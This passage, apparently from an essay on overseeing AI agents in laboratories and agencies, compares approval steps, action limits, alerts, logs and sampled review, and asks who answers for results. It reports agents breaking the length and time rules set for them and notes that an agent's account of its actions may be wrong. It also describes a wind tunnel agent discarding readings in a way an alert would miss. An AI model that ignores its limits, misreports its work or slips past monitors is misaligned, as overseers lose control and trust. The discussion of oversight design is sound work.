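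The effort the check takes matters as much as the scores. The graders had spent months on the same questions, and Kirgis and colleagues say reviews of this depth take days. An agency could review a few important projects this way, but not every task its staff give to an agent.

### Who can stop an automated experiment

Mistakes can be more serious when an agent controls equipment. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The accelerator supplies more than 40 experimental stations at once, and any interruption to its beam usually means losing at least half an hour.

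In their example, a user asked the agent to move a set of magnets through the range they had recently covered and back while measuring the size of the beam. The agent wrote a complete plan, found the right control channels and generated the scripts. It could read data freely, but an operator had to approve any change to the control system. The framework also lets a laboratory limit which settings an agent may change and by how much. Each run leaves a record of the code and results.

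The operator's approval appears to cover a whole script, which may contain dozens of magnet settings, so she can examine the experiment as a whole. Hellert and colleagues don't report how often operators refused or corrected a script. They say the agent cut preparation from several hours to a few minutes, but the measurement still took about an hour. If preparation had taken four hours, the whole job would now be less than five times faster. Giving the operator ten minutes for a careful review would preserve most of that gain, so there is good reason to allow it.

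At Argonne National Laboratory, an AI "advisor" monitors Polybot, an automated laboratory that makes and tests electronic materials. If performance declines, the advisor alerts the researchers, who decide whether to change strategy, according to Dailing in *“AI advisor” helps self-driving labs share control*. The researchers don't have to watch every test, but an experiment that performs well on the wrong measure may not trigger an alert.

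At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Yongtao Liu builds microscopes that automatically select their next measurement. In the laboratory's *AI helps Yongtao Liu build self-driving lab experiments*, he warns that an apparent discovery is often only noise or an instrument fault. Software that assumes a signal with one peak may learn something false when the material produces two, and repeat the error at high speed. Liu's system trains its model only on data that fit the model's assumptions and holds the rest back for separate review. Under the same rule, the wind tunnel's strange readings would have gone to the engineer.

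An agent can sometimes stop the work itself. In August 2026, Anthropic described early uses of a standard that lets agents operate laboratory instruments. At the University of Washington, an agent watches a reaction that copies DNA and halts it at the right moment. Genentech's researchers had to explain to an agent that errors were physical failures caused by foaming samples, not software bugs. An agent that makes this mistake may keep rewriting its code while the samples spoil. Both examples come from Anthropic, which developed the standard and gave no error rates for either.

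It would be sensible for most laboratories to let many people and some software stop an experiment, but only a named scientist restart it. An unnecessary stop may waste a sample, while an unnecessary restart may damage the instrument. Berkeley would have to be more selective, because stopping the beam interrupts everyone else's experiments. Leonel, Du and Eyal (2026) argue in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* that keeping people meaningfully engaged with opaque systems is harder than keeping them present. A technician who can stop an experiment, for example, needs to know what a normal run looks like.

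### Alternatives to step-by-step approval

An agency can limit which actions an agent may take. Darapaneni and colleagues call this "action control", and distinguish it from controlling which data a system may read. In the wind tunnel case, the agent could be allowed to read the original data but not to alter them or send commands to the tunnel. The agent can still make mistakes within these limits, such as choosing the wrong readings to discard. If the limits are too tight, the agent will keep requesting exceptions and overload the engineer again.

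The limit also has to be enforced by something other than the agent's instructions, because the agent may not follow them. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents how long the papers could be and how much time to spend exploring, and the agents broke both rules.

Another option is to require approval only for irreversible actions. If 30 of the 600 daily requests are for such actions, the engineer has 12 minutes for each. But someone has to classify the actions correctly. Deleting a file is reversible only if there is a backup, and changing a setting may use up an irreplaceable sample even if the setting can be changed back. A series of harmless-looking steps can also lead to a bad decision without ever triggering a request, as happened in the research projects.

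Alerts for unusual behaviour let a person remain on the loop without watching constantly. They work best when someone knows in advance what would be suspicious. An alert for erratic results would have missed the wind tunnel error, because discarding the readings made the curve smoother. An alert triggered whenever the agent discarded more than 1 per cent of the data might have caught it, but it would also have raised some false alarms.

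A complete log allows an investigator to trace a result back through the agent's actions to the original data. It has to record the actions themselves, since the agent's own account may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking such accounts against the raw record, which software could do for simple facts such as which files changed. A log of hundreds of pages that nobody reads can't prevent an accident and is useful only for investigating one afterward.

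Reviewing a sample of finished work takes less work than approving every action. Faas and colleagues expect this kind of delayed review to become more common as agents spread, because it can cover larger volumes. Reviewers can use it to estimate how often routine work is wrong, but an error may already have caused harm by the time they find it. Sampling is of little use to an office that runs three large and very different projects a year.

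Several of these measures together would suit the wind tunnel. The agent would have read-only access to the original data, software would alert the engineer if the agent discarded too many readings, and she would approve the method before the agent analysed the full week of data. She would make three or four decisions that affect the result instead of 200 that mostly don't. These measures would still miss an error that did not trigger an alert and that she didn't know to look for.

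### Whether setting the goal is enough to answer for the result

One view is that the person who set the goal should answer for the result even if she never saw the steps. She chose to use an agent, and could have given it a smaller task or stricter limits. Managers already answer for work they didn't watch. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that people should take full responsibility for the tests and could then treat the code as a black box. On this view, people who delegate work to an agent remain responsible for it, and exercise that responsibility through their instructions and checks.

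The opposite answer is that she lacked the knowledge and control that make blame fair. A manager can question an employee, rely on their professional training and share responsibility with them, but an agent can't share responsibility, and its explanation may not match what it did. The person using the agent may not have chosen how it was set up either. Another developer in the same study used an agent that a different team had set up, and didn't think they could choose the model behind it.

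The first answer is more convincing when the person could set limits and arrange checks. According to GEN, a biotechnology magazine, people in AI-enabled laboratories should set constraints and risks and interpret the results, as well as choose the goal. Someone who could have done this and didn't should answer for that choice. If the agency fixed the settings and gave a reviewer 600 approvals a day, the managers who designed the job should answer for most of what she missed.

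It would be fair to ask the wind tunnel engineer why she let the agent discard readings without limit, but less fair to blame her for the particular readings it discarded unless she had a log of them and enough time to read it.
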